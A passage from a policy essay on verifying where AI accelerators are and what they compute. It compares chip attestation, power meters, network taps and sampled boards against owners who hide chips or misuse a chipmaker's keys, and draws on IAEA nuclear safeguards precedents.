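- The owner does the same but also has the maker's stolen signing key. It uses the key to certify ordinary computers, which answer for the 500 missing accelerators.
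- All 10,000 are present and 3,000 secretly train a model. The maker's firmware falsely reports that they run an approved version.

The regulator has a meter on each accelerator's supply cable, a tap on the outside links and a laboratory that examines 60 boards chosen at random.

| Evidence | Owner lies without help | Maker's signing key is stolen | Maker's firmware misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
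| Chip attestations | 500 chips don't answer, but no sign of training | Nothing | Nothing |
| Power meters | Missing chips and probably the training | Probably both, unless the fake devices imitate a real chip's current | Probably the training |
| Network tap | The trained model, if it leaves through the tapped links | The same | The same |
| 60 sampled boards | 95 per cent chance of finding a missing chip, but no sign of training | The same | The false reporting, if the laboratory can recognize it |

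Attestation works best when the owner has no help. It can check all 10,000 chips within minutes at almost no cost, whereas sampling 60 boards requires an inspector's visit and could cost $1.8 million if the laboratory destroys them. In the first case, attestation reveals the missing chips, though some of the 500 that don't respond might be under repair. It would also expose the fake devices in the second case if the regulator had recorded every public key when the chips arrived.

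Baker and colleagues propose that chips also sign records of their workloads. These records could reveal the training in the first case, but false firmware could omit it. Anyone who stole the chips' own keys could forge whatever records the owner wanted.

The meters do best in the table, but their result is the least certain because it depends on experiments with a single H200 and a small model. It also assumes one meter per accelerator. With a single meter for the building, the 500 missing chips would reduce the site's maximum power by only 5 per cent, and the owner could blame the drop on fewer users.

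### The case for relying on the chipmaker

The best argument for relying on the chipmaker is that its evidence already exists, and a regulator that waited for something better would have none in the meantime. Nvidia's services check chips every day, while network taps and tamper-proof meters for data centres are still designs or laboratory prototypes. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so fitting a meter to each accelerator would be an enormous project.

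Nothing outside the chip can fully replace the maker's evidence either. Only the designer can build a key and measuring circuits into the silicon. Baker and colleagues say built-in features offer the greatest transparency, because outside devices have to infer what the chip is doing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing a chip as it solves puzzles, since the time it takes might show how much other work it is doing. This could help when the regulator trusts neither the chip nor the computer it sits in, but it gives far less detail than a signed report.

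Confidentiality is another reason to rely on the chipmaker's attestation reports. Earlier work cited by Gargiulo and Kulp used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. A foreign regulator's probe could therefore be used for spying, and data-centre owners would have good reason to refuse it. An attestation report reveals much less. A slower probe might leak less, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one reading in 256 barely affected their detector, but they didn't test whether this would prevent someone from stealing a model.

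The nuclear record supports this side too. Tolk and Zendel concluded that inspectors at automated plants had to share instruments, and an accelerator is far more compact and closed than a plant. At Rokkasho, the IAEA relies on the operator's own sensors for 80 tanks, even though the operator has a much stronger motive to falsify readings than a chipmaker usually does. Tolk and colleagues also warn that the access inspectors need for authentication can be intrusive and disrupt a plant. Inspectors with probes and sealed boxes could cause the same problems in a data centre.

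### The case for independent evidence

The opposing argument also draws on Rokkasho, where the IAEA accepts the operator's signals from 80 tanks partly because it has its own gauges on 12 others and analyses its own samples. A regulator with only the chip maker's certificates, reference values and verdicts would be like inspectors with no gauges of their own. More reports from Nvidia wouldn't help, because they could all be false for the same reason.

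The IAEA's rules concern who could alter the evidence, so a chipmaker's good reputation doesn't satisfy them. Even with Euratom, which runs no plants, the IAEA kept its own checks and refused to delegate safeguards. Letting a chipmaker measure the chips, set the correct values and judge the result is very close to delegation.

Chipmakers sometimes make honest mistakes too. An outside meter might reveal a firmware error that affected every report, just as the IAEA discovered at Karlsruhe that the operator was filtering its samples.

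Some independent evidence needs no new equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and that OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4. Anyone in a group that size could reveal a hidden training run. However, a State could choose a small, loyal team, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

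The two sides disagree mainly about who the adversary is. A US export regulator worried that a foreign owner will resell its chips can get much of the evidence it needs from the chipmaker, provided that the regulator also counts chips on site. Rival States that promise each other to limit training need independent evidence, because one of them is home to the chipmaker, but the available instruments can't yet provide enough of it.

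### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some differences between plutonium and computing limit what the safeguards rules can achieve. Eight kilograms of plutonium remains a significant quantity regardless of engineering progress, but developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of AI capability. Baker and colleagues therefore expect outside devices to be most useful early in an agreement, when a small share of undeclared computing matters less. This trend affects the threshold for a significant amount of computing, not the rules about who may alter an instrument. But a meter that is adequate today might not be in three years, even if nobody tampers with it.

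IAEA inspectors can enter plants because States signed agreements that let them in, but most owners of AI chips have agreed to nothing similar. A regulator could make inspections a condition of an export licence, which would give it access to new chips abroad. That condition wouldn't bind a State that makes its own chips or bought them earlier. Without a treaty, a regulator can still use the safeguards rules to judge how much its evidence is worth, but the rules don't give it access to the chips.

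The most practical objection may be that the IAEA's procedure is slow. The developers of the signal-copying box signed their first agreement in 2006, and its trial in a working plant came nine years later. Chipmakers release new accelerators far more often than that, so a regulator that followed the procedure for each one might always be testing an old chip. Instruments outside the chip partly avoid this problem, because the same current probe can be used on a newer accelerator. The regulator would still have to record new reference patterns for each model, under supervision, before the probe was useful.
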